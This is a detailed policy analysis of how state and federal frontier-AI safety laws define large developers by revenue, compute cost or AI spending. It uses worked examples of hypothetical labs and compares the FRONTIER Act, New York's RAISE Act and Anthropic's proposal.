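Suppose a new lab raises $3 billion from investors, none of whom controls it. On March 1, 2027, it begins a training run that will take 3 × 10^26 operations. It releases the model on October 1 and earns $80 million that month, $150 million in November and $220 million in December.

| Date | What has happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Training begins; revenue in 2026 was zero | Frontier developer |
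| October 1, 2027 | The lab releases the model and starts selling access | Frontier developer |
| January 1, 2028 | Revenue in 2027 was $450 million | Frontier developer |
| During 2028 | Sales reach $4 billion for the year | Frontier developer |
| January 1, 2029 | Revenue in 2028 was $4 billion | Large frontier developer |

The lab enters the upper tier 22 months after it started training and 15 months after it released the model. Until then, it needs no safety framework in any of the three states. Illinois begins requiring audits in January 2028, but this lab's obligation starts a year later. In December 2027, its annualized revenue already exceeds $2.6 billion, and it may well have trained a successor model by the time the upper tier applies.

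With another $60 million in autumn sales, the lab would have earned $510 million in 2027 and become a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028. The definition has no grace period, so the lab would have needed a framework immediately, probably before it had closed its December accounts. It would also have needed a current disclosure statement to keep operating the model in New York.

The same lab, with the same model, staff and security, would have been in the upper tier from March 1, 2027, if a company with $10 billion in sales had owned it. If the lab never sold anything, it would stay in the lower tier for as long as investors supported it.

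### A wealthy lab without customers

This outcome appears to conflict with the legislature's stated aim. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition of a large frontier developer so that it applies to "well-resourced frontier developers," and a lab with $3 billion in the bank is well resourced. The revenue test was meant to spare developers that can't afford to comply, but this lab easily can.

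Defenders can reasonably answer that training a frontier model is so expensive that few developers can keep doing it without customers, so most will reach the upper tier eventually. Until then, they still have some obligations. Revenue also fits well with the criteria the department has to apply, since it is a single known figure that outsiders can check. A private company's revenue isn't always public, but a regulator could ask for the accounts.

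The delay is still a serious weakness, because the late duties include those through which the state would learn what a model can do. The state also learns the least from the lower tier about a lab that hasn't released anything, as is the case for a lab without revenue. Spending, the measure that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, would be a better guide to a lab's resources, and the FRONTIER Act, one of the 2026 proposals in Congress, takes up the idea. A lab has to spend before or during training, so a spending test could catch it much earlier. A legislature that wanted to keep the revenue test could cover labs that meet either a revenue or a spending threshold.

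### Does the line follow the risk?

Chilson mainly objects that the exemption contradicts the law's own rationale, since a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer because a lean startup made it. Chilson also doubts that the risks are large or that the law would reduce them much, and thinks its costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size. The exemption is inconsistent with the law's rationale even if Chilson is wrong about those points.

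Chilson also presents the case for the carveout. Compliance is expensive, so a law that applied in full to newcomers could protect the companies already at the frontier from competition, and some small developers might never attempt a frontier model. Chilson, though, attributes the carveout to Wiener's coalition-building, which fits the committee's account of why the figure rose.

The practical case for exempting small developers is strongest for the audit and weakest for the risk assessment. A startup that can pay for 10^26 operations can also pay a few people to test whether the model helps with biological weapons and write up the results. If the legislature had moved only the risk assessment into the lower tier, small developers would still have to look for dangers and the revenue threshold would decide how much process they need, which raising or lowering the threshold can't achieve.

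The legislature partly concedes the point in its finding, which Chilson quotes, that smaller companies' models may one day require another law. This finding justifies the exemption if small developers stay well behind the frontier and the state notices when they catch up. The July bill made someone responsible for noticing. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology might raise the issue when it reviews the definitions, but the state will have little information from small developers on which to base a warning.

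Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's limited scope but says its value depends partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of the frontier. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments support a law with light requirements better than they support a revenue exemption, because transparency costs developers comparatively little and there is less reason to excuse any of them from it.

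### Staying under the line

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports another worry, that the law creates a regulatory cliff. Some companies might keep their training runs just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. The article replies that the law is meant to regulate only systems that endanger society as a whole. That is a good defense of the compute threshold but not much of one for the revenue threshold, since a company below it can develop a model that is just as dangerous.

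A better reply is that the cliff is small compared with the rewards of growth. In the earlier example, where the duties cost $2 million a year, stopping at $500 million made financial sense only for a developer whose revenue would otherwise have been less than $510 million. If audits and other duties cost $10 million, that limit would rise to $550 million. The lab in the timeline, selling $220 million a month in December, would go from $500 million to $550 million in about a week.

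Shifting the timing of sales is a cheaper way to stay under the threshold. If the lab expects to finish 2027 with $510 million in revenue, it could postpone $15 million in contracts until January and delay entering the upper tier by a year. Accounting rules limit a company's freedom to choose when to record a sale, but it can still sign a customer two weeks later. Averaging revenue over several years would make this tactic less effective, but a fast-growing developer would then enter the upper tier even later. Counting the most recent twelve months at the end of each quarter would catch growth sooner but require more paperwork.

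Chilson mentions that thresholds could also favor large buyers that outsource the regulated activity to small, exempt firms. For example, a big company might pay a startup to train a frontier model. The revenue test partly prevents this, because the payment counts as the startup's revenue and a large enough contract would put the startup over the $500 million threshold the following year. But if the big company instead buys shares without taking control, the money isn't revenue and the startup stays in the lower tier.

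### Startups that do not feel protected

Some startup representatives dispute that these laws spare startups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, impose costs far beyond their states' borders and burden even small developers with no ties to those states. *How California just got AI regulation all wrong* (Day, 2025), which a network of startup founders and investors republished, objects to state-by-state regulation of AI models and calls for a federal framework.

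This criticism of the revenue-tested laws is mostly wrong for now. A typical AI startup builds its product on someone else's model. It has not trained a model anywhere near the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so it has no obligations under these laws, whatever its revenue. The revenue threshold helps only the very few young developers that train frontier models themselves. They still have to publish a short report and prepare to report incidents under deadlines that differ from state to state, which is a modest burden.

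The complaint may become more accurate as training gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cites a forecast of around 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If small companies develop some of these models, the lower tier will start to cover ordinary startups, and the revenue threshold will matter to many more developers.

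Chilson advises companies that rely on the carveout to plan as though it will narrow or vanish once the political will exists. California took a step in that direction in September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking other companies. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked the state's Government Operations Agency to advise on several changes, including a requirement that all large frontier developers have outside evaluators working inside their labs. Such a rule would add another expensive duty for developers above the revenue threshold.

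The governor's office summarized the agency's recommendations on November 18 in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agency proposes that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If the legislature adopted these recommendations without a size threshold, a lab with no revenue would need independent testing from its first training run.

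## Compute-cost tests and why New York dropped its own

A lab that relies on investors' money can stay below a revenue threshold for years. But it can't train a frontier model without a great deal of computing, so a test based on compute cost would cover it once it completed a large enough training run. California's legislature passed such a test in 2024 and New York's passed one in 2025, but neither state uses one today.

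California's test was in Senate Bill 1047, an earlier bill by Wiener. It would have covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have taken on duties for the new version. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) explains that a lower second threshold is appealing because a modest amount of further training can substantially change what a capable model can do. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous.

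### The RAISE Act as signed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Hochul signed it on December 19. The text she signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and had a compute cost above $100 million. It also counted a model that a developer made from such a model by knowledge distillation, at a compute cost above $5 million. Distillation means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

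The act applied its duties only to large developers, meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. They had to publish a safety protocol and report incidents within 72 hours. They also could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

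The $100 million total added nothing for a developer that trained its own frontier model from scratch, because one such model already cost more than that. The total mattered only for companies that distilled other companies' models. According to sources cited in Lapowsky's article *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, legislators wrote the distillation clause so that the law would cover a company like DeepSeek. The text doesn't clearly achieve that. A company that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have had a frontier model, but it would not have been a large developer until it had made 17 of them. The clause had more effect on companies the act already covered, because it extended their duties to their more expensive distilled models.

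Some accounts instead define a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million overall. That definition comes from the New York State Senate's first print of the bill, dated March 2025, which set no minimum cost for distilled models. Legislators later moved the $5 million figure to the distillation clause, which spared covered developers from writing a safety protocol for every cheap distillation.

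The New York State Senate's amending bill, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, repealed all of the original definitions and replaced the cost test with the $500 million revenue test. It also moved the act's start date from the 90th day after the original signing to January 1, 2027. That 90th day was March 19, so the original act may technically have been in force for the eight days before Hochul signed the amendment.

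Several legal summaries still describe the old test. A post by the law firm Alston & Bird sets out the signed definitions correctly but presents them as the law taking effect in March 2026. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* says New York uses spending thresholds where California uses revenue. Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, anticipates the revenue test but keeps the $100 million compute-cost test alongside it, a combination New York never adopted. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* reports the repeal correctly, but its description of the original thresholds matches the March print, not the signed act.

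### Pricing a training run

The RAISE Act priced the computing in a model's final training run using "the average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training".

The result is a notional cost, which may differ a lot from what the developer paid. One advantage is that developers can't get under the threshold by negotiating a better price. Suppose a lab owns its chips and spends the equivalent of $1.20 an hour on running and replacing each one, while the published rental price is $2. A run of 70 million chip-hours would cost the lab $84 million, but its compute cost under the act would be $140 million. The act would also use the published price for a lab that gets a large discount from a cloud company that has invested in it.

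The calculation has two steps:

GPU-hours = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)

compute cost = GPU-hours × hourly price

A GPU is the type of chip most developers use for training, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Peak speed is the number of operations per second the chip can perform in ideal conditions. Utilization is the share of peak speed the chip reaches in practice, which is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

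NVIDIA's H100, a successor to the A100, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization, it performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 32,500 chips would take about 90 days to finish the run, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

The newer B200 is more than twice as fast, and faster still with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but now used by some developers for much of their training. The act counted operations regardless of the size of the numbers. The hourly prices in this table are assumptions, since real prices vary between providers and can change within months. The last column doesn't depend on them, because it gives the hourly price at which a run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million.

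| Chip | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | GPU-hours at 40% utilization | Assumed hourly price | Compute cost | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 70 million | $2 | $140 million | $1.42 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,250 | 31 million | $4 | $123 million | $3.24 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4,500 | 15 million | $4 | $62 million | $6.48 |

Switching to the newer chip saves only 12 percent at these prices, because it costs twice as much to rent. Switching to 8-bit numbers would halve the cost if utilization stayed the same, but utilization tends to fall, so the actual saving is somewhat smaller.

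Because the act joined its two conditions with "and", only the higher threshold mattered. With H100s at $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so every model above the compute threshold would also have been above the cost threshold, and the cost threshold made no difference. With B200s and 8-bit numbers, $100 million buys about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so a developer could exceed the compute threshold by 60 percent without being covered. In June 2025, a commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a close reading of the bill, noticed this problem and predicted that cheaper hardware would make it easier to exploit.

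One advantage of this drift is that it keeps the law focused on the biggest spenders. A dollar threshold allows more operations as computing gets cheaper, whereas a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models. But training methods also improve, so a model that costs $95 million in 2028 may be much more capable than one that cost $140 million in 2025, and the law would have covered only the older one.

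The test also favors labs that use their chips more efficiently. On B200 chips using 16-bit numbers, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $123 million at 40 percent utilization but $99 million at 50 percent. Two labs could therefore train equally dangerous models, and the test would cover only the less efficient lab.

The phrase "average published market prices" is also ambiguous. Cloud companies publish one price for hourly rentals and lower ones for commitments of a year or more, and large customers often negotiate privately. If the published average for an H100 were $4 an hour instead of $2, the same run would cost $281 million. The act didn't specify which prices to average or how to treat a developer's own chips if nobody rents them out. Mowshowitz still considered the definition about as clear and generous to developers as anyone could hope. These details would not have mattered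 for a lab spending several times the threshold.

### Which computing counts

The March print counted the compute used in "training a model". The signed act counted only the "final training run" and didn't define that term. A developer might reasonably have counted the main run plus the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the main run alone, or, on the most literal reading, only the last round of training.

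Casper and colleagues propose a much broader rule, under which a developer would count all the technical costs and compute that go into developing a model. That includes failed and discarded versions, creating training data, and training any larger teacher model used for distillation, but not staff or hardware purchases. The figures below are for a hypothetical lab.

| Computing | Cost | RAISE Act as signed | Casper and colleagues |
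|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $90 million | Counted | Counted |
| Failed runs and discarded versions | $40 million | Not counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | $30 million | Not counted | Counted |
| Training a teacher model | $60 million | Not counted | Counted |
| Work done only to reduce risks to society | $10 million | Not counted | Exempt |
| Total that counts | | $90 million | $220 million |

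This lab would be under New York's original threshold although it had spent more than twice that amount on getting to its model.

DeepSeek, for example, reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. Casper and colleagues object that the true cost was much higher, because V3 learned from R1, a more powerful DeepSeek model whose cost the company did not report. They argue that if a law counted costs as DeepSeek did, developers would shift as much of their spending as possible into the stages left out of the count.

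The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published the main competing guidelines in 2024. It recommends counting only the training that runs from start to finish and leaving out discarded versions and repeated calculations. Casper and colleagues think this invites developers to hide substantial parts of development. But a developer can apply the industry's rule before training starts. Under the broader rule, a lab that expects to spend $80 million might cross the threshold only because two runs failed, and it would then have to decide how much of its general research belonged to that model. Casper and colleagues accept that such gray areas are inevitable.

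They also allow two exemptions. Under the first, developers would not have to count the cost behind models and data that others give away for free, partly because nobody can reliably find out what it was. A lab could exploit this by releasing its own half-finished model and then building on it as a free resource. Regulators could prevent this by continuing to count anything the same developer had released in, say, the six months before it started work. The second exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of training data or testing for national security dangers. Without it, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to do less safety testing. But much safety work also makes a model more useful, so the developer would have to justify each exemption in writing.

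Such justifications would go into an itemized report that officials could audit. Developers could estimate where they lack exact figures, for example when they buy answers from another company's model and don't know how much computing produced them. In that case, the invoice makes the cost easier to verify than the compute.

The first print of New York's bill would have required large developers to tell the attorney general each year how much they had spent in total on computing to train their frontier models. The maximum fine was 5 percent of that total for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones, so a developer that had spent $400 million could have been fined up to $20 million and then up to $60 million. Linking fines to size makes sense, but it would also have given developers a second reason to underestimate their costs. The signed act set fixed maximums of $10 million and $30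 million and dropped the yearly report. Each developer would have assessed its own compute cost, and without the report the state would have had no routine way to discover mistakes.

Casper and colleagues would also impose duties when either the cost or the compute threshold is crossed. They point out that a developer can trade one for the other. For example, it can pay people to write data, which takes no computing, or generate the data with a model, which costs less but takes a lot of computing. California's vetoed bill and the RAISE Act instead required both thresholds to be crossed. If New York had required only one, cheaper chips would not have left some models above 10^26 operations uncovered. The law could also have been less precise about prices, since the compute threshold would have covered the doubtful cases.

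### What the change did to coverage

The repeal most benefited developers with large training runs and little revenue. The lab in the earlier timeline trains its first model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $420 million on H100s at $2 an hour. The original act would have required it to publish a safety protocol before releasing the model in October 2027, whereas the revenue test requires no safety framework until January 2029. The original act also counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training and evaluation, so keeping the model in-house would not necessarily have postponed the duties.

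The cost test would also have covered developers in countries such as China, where revenues are generally lower, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

The amended law is broader in another respect. The original act had no lower tier, so a developer that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $95 million would have had no obligations, even if it belonged to one of the richest companies in the world. Every developer above 10^26 operations must now produce at least a transparency report and incident reports, whatever its revenue or the cost of the run. However, the amended act provides for civil penalties only against large frontier developers, and the law firm Davis Polk points out that it has no enforcement provision for other frontier developers that mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

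The cost test would not have burdened ordinary startups. The Chamber of Progress, which later opposed SB 53, called the RAISE Act an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups. Mowshowitz replied that none of them would have had to do anything. He thought only one model at the time, xAI's Grok 3, was likely to be above 10^26 operations.

### The reasons on record

According to Lapowsky's sources, Hochul's proposal in December 2025 replaced the entire text of the RAISE Act, including its cost test, with a minimally changed version of California's SB 53, which included the revenue test. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported the same replacement from people who had seen the document. Governors of New York often sign a bill on the condition that legislators amend it soon afterward, and Hochul used that procedure here.

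Hochul's main public argument was for uniformity. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Uniformity is convenient for developers, but it would have been an equally good reason to adopt any other test California had chosen, so it doesn't show that revenue is the better measure.

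In her approval memo, Hochul gives a different reason, that the bill imposed broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". She seems to have been objecting to what developers had to do, though those words would also fit the undefined "final training run" quite well. In the passage quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she goes on to describe safety frameworks with standardized criteria and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but doesn't mention how to measure developers' size.

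Industry pressure probably mattered too. Berman and Oberfield write that aggressive lobbying by technology companies and others led Hochul to soften the bill. Lapowsky reports that a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. A political fund financed by the same firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was running an advertisement against Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly and was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the fund had scared the governor, but her spokesperson said donations don't affect her decisions. The lobbying doesn't explain every detail, since Lapowsky's sources also said that New York's technology association had preferred parts of the RAISE Act to California's text.

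The legislators negotiated some of their provisions back, including the 72-hour deadline, and gained the new oversight office. Route Fifty lists the cost test and the ban on releasing unsafe models among the major components they gave up.

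## Tests based on total AI spending

New York's cost test was based on the cost of a single training run. A broader test counts everything a developer spends on AI development, including salaries, data and failed experiments. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would apply to a company that spends at least $1 billion a year on covered AI research and development.

A test based on total AI spending avoids some of the accounting problems of one based on a single model's cost, because the developer only has to decide whether money was spent on AI development, not which model or training run it was spent on.

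The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) includes a version of this test. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026.

### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

A developer enters the lowest tier when it trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, as in the state laws. For the two higher tiers, it must also meet conditions on both revenue and spending. The developer counts its affiliates' figures along with its own.

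| Tier | Revenue in the past 36 months | AI spending in the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency report with each new model, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly outside audit, registration, regular reports on risks from internal use |
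| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. An auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework, while a licensed body assesses whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill defines good enough as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these bodies.

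The lowest tier of the federal FRONTIER Act is stricter than its state counterparts in two ways. First, it counts unauthorized access to a model's weights and any loss of control of the model as incidents, whereas California requires a startup to report the theft of its frontier model only if someone is hurt. Second, it allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation for every frontier developer, with each day counting as a new violation, whereas New York's amended act has no civil penalties for developers below its revenue line.

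The transparency report is less of an improvement than it seems. It must include the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk only if they were made under a safety framework, which developers in the lowest tier don't need. A small developer that never tested its model could leave those entries blank.

### Totals for three years, checked every month

The size conditions use three-year totals, so the annual amounts they require are lower than the stated figures. Spending $1 billion over 36 months averages $333 million a year, a third of the rate in Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause. Revenue of $50 million over the same period averages less than $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the state threshold. A very large developer averages at least $3.3 billion a year in AI spending and more than $1.7 billion in revenue.

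The federal bill would base a developer's status on its totals on the first day of each calendar month. Postponing contracts from December to January would therefore usually gain a developer only a month, whereas it can gain a year under the state laws. Large payments would also stay in the total for three years, so a lab that finishes an expensive training run and then cuts its budget wouldn't drop out of the tier the following January.

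Because the check is monthly, a fast-growing developer could qualify as large unexpectedly, so the bill, unlike the state laws, includes a grace period. The developer has until 90 days after it qualifies or a year after the law's enactment, whichever is later, to publish its framework, hire an auditor and register.

The bill adopts Ball and Ramakrishnan's measure but not their idea that the duties should cover everything risky a company does. It requires a framework that applies to each of the developer's frontier models, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations can fall outside it even if its developer spends more on AI than any other company. A company that spends $20 billion on AI but never starts a training run above 10^26 operations has no duties under the bill.

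### What counts as AI spending

The bill defines "AI-related development expenditures" as amounts a developer has paid or incurred for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the developer treats them in its accounts or on its tax return.

Under the bill, the full price of chips can count toward the spending threshold at the time of purchase. Accountants would normally capitalize the purchase, recording the chips as an asset and spreading the cost over their useful life. Suppose a lab pays $900 million for chips that it expects to use for five years. Its accounts would show an expense of $180 million a year, or $540 million over three years. Under the bill, the whole $900 million can count immediately, which leaves the lab only $100 million short of the threshold. A lab's estimate of how long its chips will last therefore doesn't affect the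 amount counted.

The harder problem is deciding which spending counts as development. Labs use the same chips to train models and to run finished models for customers, and the second use isn't on the bill's list. If the lab uses its chips for training 60 percent of the time, perhaps $540 million of the purchase should count. But the bill doesn't explain how to divide the cost, or what happens if the lab buys the chips for customers and later switches them to training. It is also unclear how to value computing that a cloud company provides in exchange for shares. These questions wouldn't matter for a developer spending several billion dollars a year, but they could determine whether a lab near the threshold meets it.

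Total AI spending includes security and evaluation costs. Casper and colleagues would have exempted some of these costs so that developers had no reason to cut safety work. The incentive to cut is weaker under a total-spending test, because safety testing is probably a small part of a billion-dollar budget. An exemption would also let developers relabel ordinary research as safety work.

Spending on AI other than foundation models also counts, because the bill uses the definition of AI in a 2020 statute, which covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A carmaker that has spent $1 billion on self-driving software would meet the spending condition from the start of its first frontier training run.

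The federal bill's definition of an affiliate seems to contain a mistake. It describes companies that control one another, or share an owner, "through an intermediary", while California's definition also includes direct control. Read literally, the federal bill would add a lab's figures to those of its grandparent company but not to those of a parent that owns it directly. A court might well read the bill more sensibly, but Congress could fix the problem with two or three words.

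Officials would also need a way to check the numbers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement that lists their owners, offices and contacts, but it doesn't have to include their AI spending. A lab that wrongly concludes its spending is below the threshold wouldn't file a statement at all. Public companies' accounts don't necessarily separate AI development from other spending, and private companies often publish no accounts. Requiring every frontier developer to file a short annual return with its revenue and AI spending would solve most of this problem at little cost.

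### Thresholds that officials may only raise

The Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but may not lower them. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must review them, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

This limit conflicts with the bill's criteria. The Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold so that the law covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, considering inflation, training costs and gains in algorithm and hardware efficiency. More efficient algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold. If a model that needs 2 × 10^26 operations today needed only 4 × 10^25 in a few years, a developer could train an equally dangerous one without being covered. The Under Secretary would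 have to consider that change but could not lower the threshold in response.

A one-way rule stops an agency from extending its own authority to smaller firms, so a startup below the thresholds knows that only Congress can bring it under the law. The rule also suits dollar thresholds reasonably well, since inflation alone would gradually pull in more developers. The case for it is much weaker for compute thresholds, where the law can fail to cover new dangers even though no one decided to exclude them.

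The federal review has to determine only whether a threshold should go up. If Congress doesn't want to delegate the power to lower thresholds, it could at least require a warning about risky smaller developers, as California's July 2025 bill would have done.

The rule matters more because the bill also restricts the states. According to the summary from Trahan's office, states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind of statute this clause targets. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27, developers below it would lose their federal duties, and the states probably couldn't impose similar ones.

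### The revenue-only draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a much longer discussion draft from early June by the same two sponsors. The draft also covered workforce development, cybersecurity and international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary published soon after the July bill, describes the bill as the draft's core provisions on frontier oversight and says that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

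In those seven weeks, the sponsors replaced the revenue test with one based on AI spending. The June draft defined large frontier developers by revenue above $500 million, as the states do, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A retailer with $10 billion in sales and $200 million in AI spending would have counted as a large frontier developer under the June draft if it began a frontier training run, but under the July bill it stays in the lowest tier until its AI spending reaches $1 billion. An AI lab with $2 billion in AI spending and $100 million in sales would meet the July threshold but not the June one.

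The July test is better in both cases. The lab almost certainly knows more about building dangerous models than the retailer does, and it has enough money to pay for an audit.

### "And" or "or" for a rich lab without sales

The July bill still requires some revenue, so it leaves out a wealthy lab that sells nothing. The AI developer Anthropic proposes a spending test that would include such a lab. Its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and *either* earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, *or* spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026).

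The lab from the earlier timeline earns its first $80 million in October 2027. The table gives the date it would first meet each size test if it spent $110 million a month on AI development from January 2027 and each law or proposal were already fully in force.

| Size test | Lab sells from October 2027 | Lab never sells anything |
|---|---|---|
| State laws: revenue | January 1, 2029 | Never |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier: revenue *and* spending | November 1, 2027 | Never |
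| Anthropic's proposal: revenue *or* spending | October 2027 | October 2027 |

(Anthropic doesn't specify how to count the year. If only completed calendar years count, its date is January 1, 2028.)

The FRONTIER Act's revenue condition does not delay coverage of the lab that sells, because its spending passes $1 billion during October and it has earned more than $50 million by the next monthly check. The condition permanently exempts the lab that never sells, even if investors give it another $30 billion.

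It is hard to see whom the condition protects. A developer that has spent $1 billion in three years isn't a struggling startup, and duties that cost $10 million a year would add 3 percent to its average annual budget of $333 million. Some labs without revenue may be nonprofits or research institutes, but their frontier models can also be stolen.

Congress would do better to drop the revenue condition and keep the spending one than to replace "and" with "or", because the bill's sponsors chose these numbers to work together. With "or", a startup with a frontier model and $20 million a year in sales would need a framework and an audit, however little it had spent. In the top tier, any retailer with more than $5 billion in sales over three years would need a licensed assessor as soon as it started a frontier training run. Dropping the revenue condition would also help in the top tier, where a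 lab that had spent $12 billion and sold $4 billion worth of services would otherwise avoid the ongoing assessment.

The bill would still give the federal government some control over a lab without sales. If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model, including its internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal possible on a new finding. But the Secretary would first have to learn of the risk. The licensed assessors, who must refer such risks within 72 hours, would work only with very large developers, and only large developers would submit regular reports on internal use. For a lab without sales, the government would depend on incident reports and on tips from employees or the public.

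Anthropic's proposal has a single tier, so a developer below both dollar thresholds has no obligations, whatever it has trained. Its spending threshold is also three times the FRONTIER Act's on an annual basis. A lab that spends $600 million a year and earns $100 million would be a large developer under the federal bill but exempt under Anthropic's test. How many developers a test covers therefore depends on how high its thresholds are, as well as on whether it joins them with "or" or "and".

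Counting only revenue from AI keeps banks and retailers from qualifying because of their other business, but it makes the figure harder to calculate. If a software company adds an AI assistant to its office programs and raises the subscription price by a fifth, someone has to decide whether the AI revenue is the increase or the whole subscription. Anthropic recommends penalties that scale with global annual revenue. To penalize a lab with no revenue, the scale would need a minimum fine or another base, such as spending.

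Anthropic is more flexible than the bill's sponsors about updating the thresholds. It acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense. Under its proposal, an agency would review the criteria at least once a year and would not be limited to raising the thresholds. Anthropic has an obvious interest in where the thresholds are set, but a test that covers large developers would also cover Anthropic.

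### Where the proposals stand

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action as of September 9. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted a committee to debate and amend the bill in September. He also wanted new rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The thresholds discussed above come from the July bill.

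Other proposals are competing with it. On the same day as Trahan's update, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced a bipartisan plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Anthropic had also been circulating a draft federal bill, which *Politico* published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

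In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the labs, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever more capable successors), and controls on the overall pace of frontier development. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan as rules for all frontier AI companies and reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

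A revenue condition would suit these duties even less than it suits those in the FRONTIER Act. Recursive self-improvement happens inside a lab, before there is a product to sell. If a speed limit applied only to developers with $50 million in sales, a lab could avoid it by keeping its models internal and using each one to build the next.

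## User-count tests and the designation of ChatGPT

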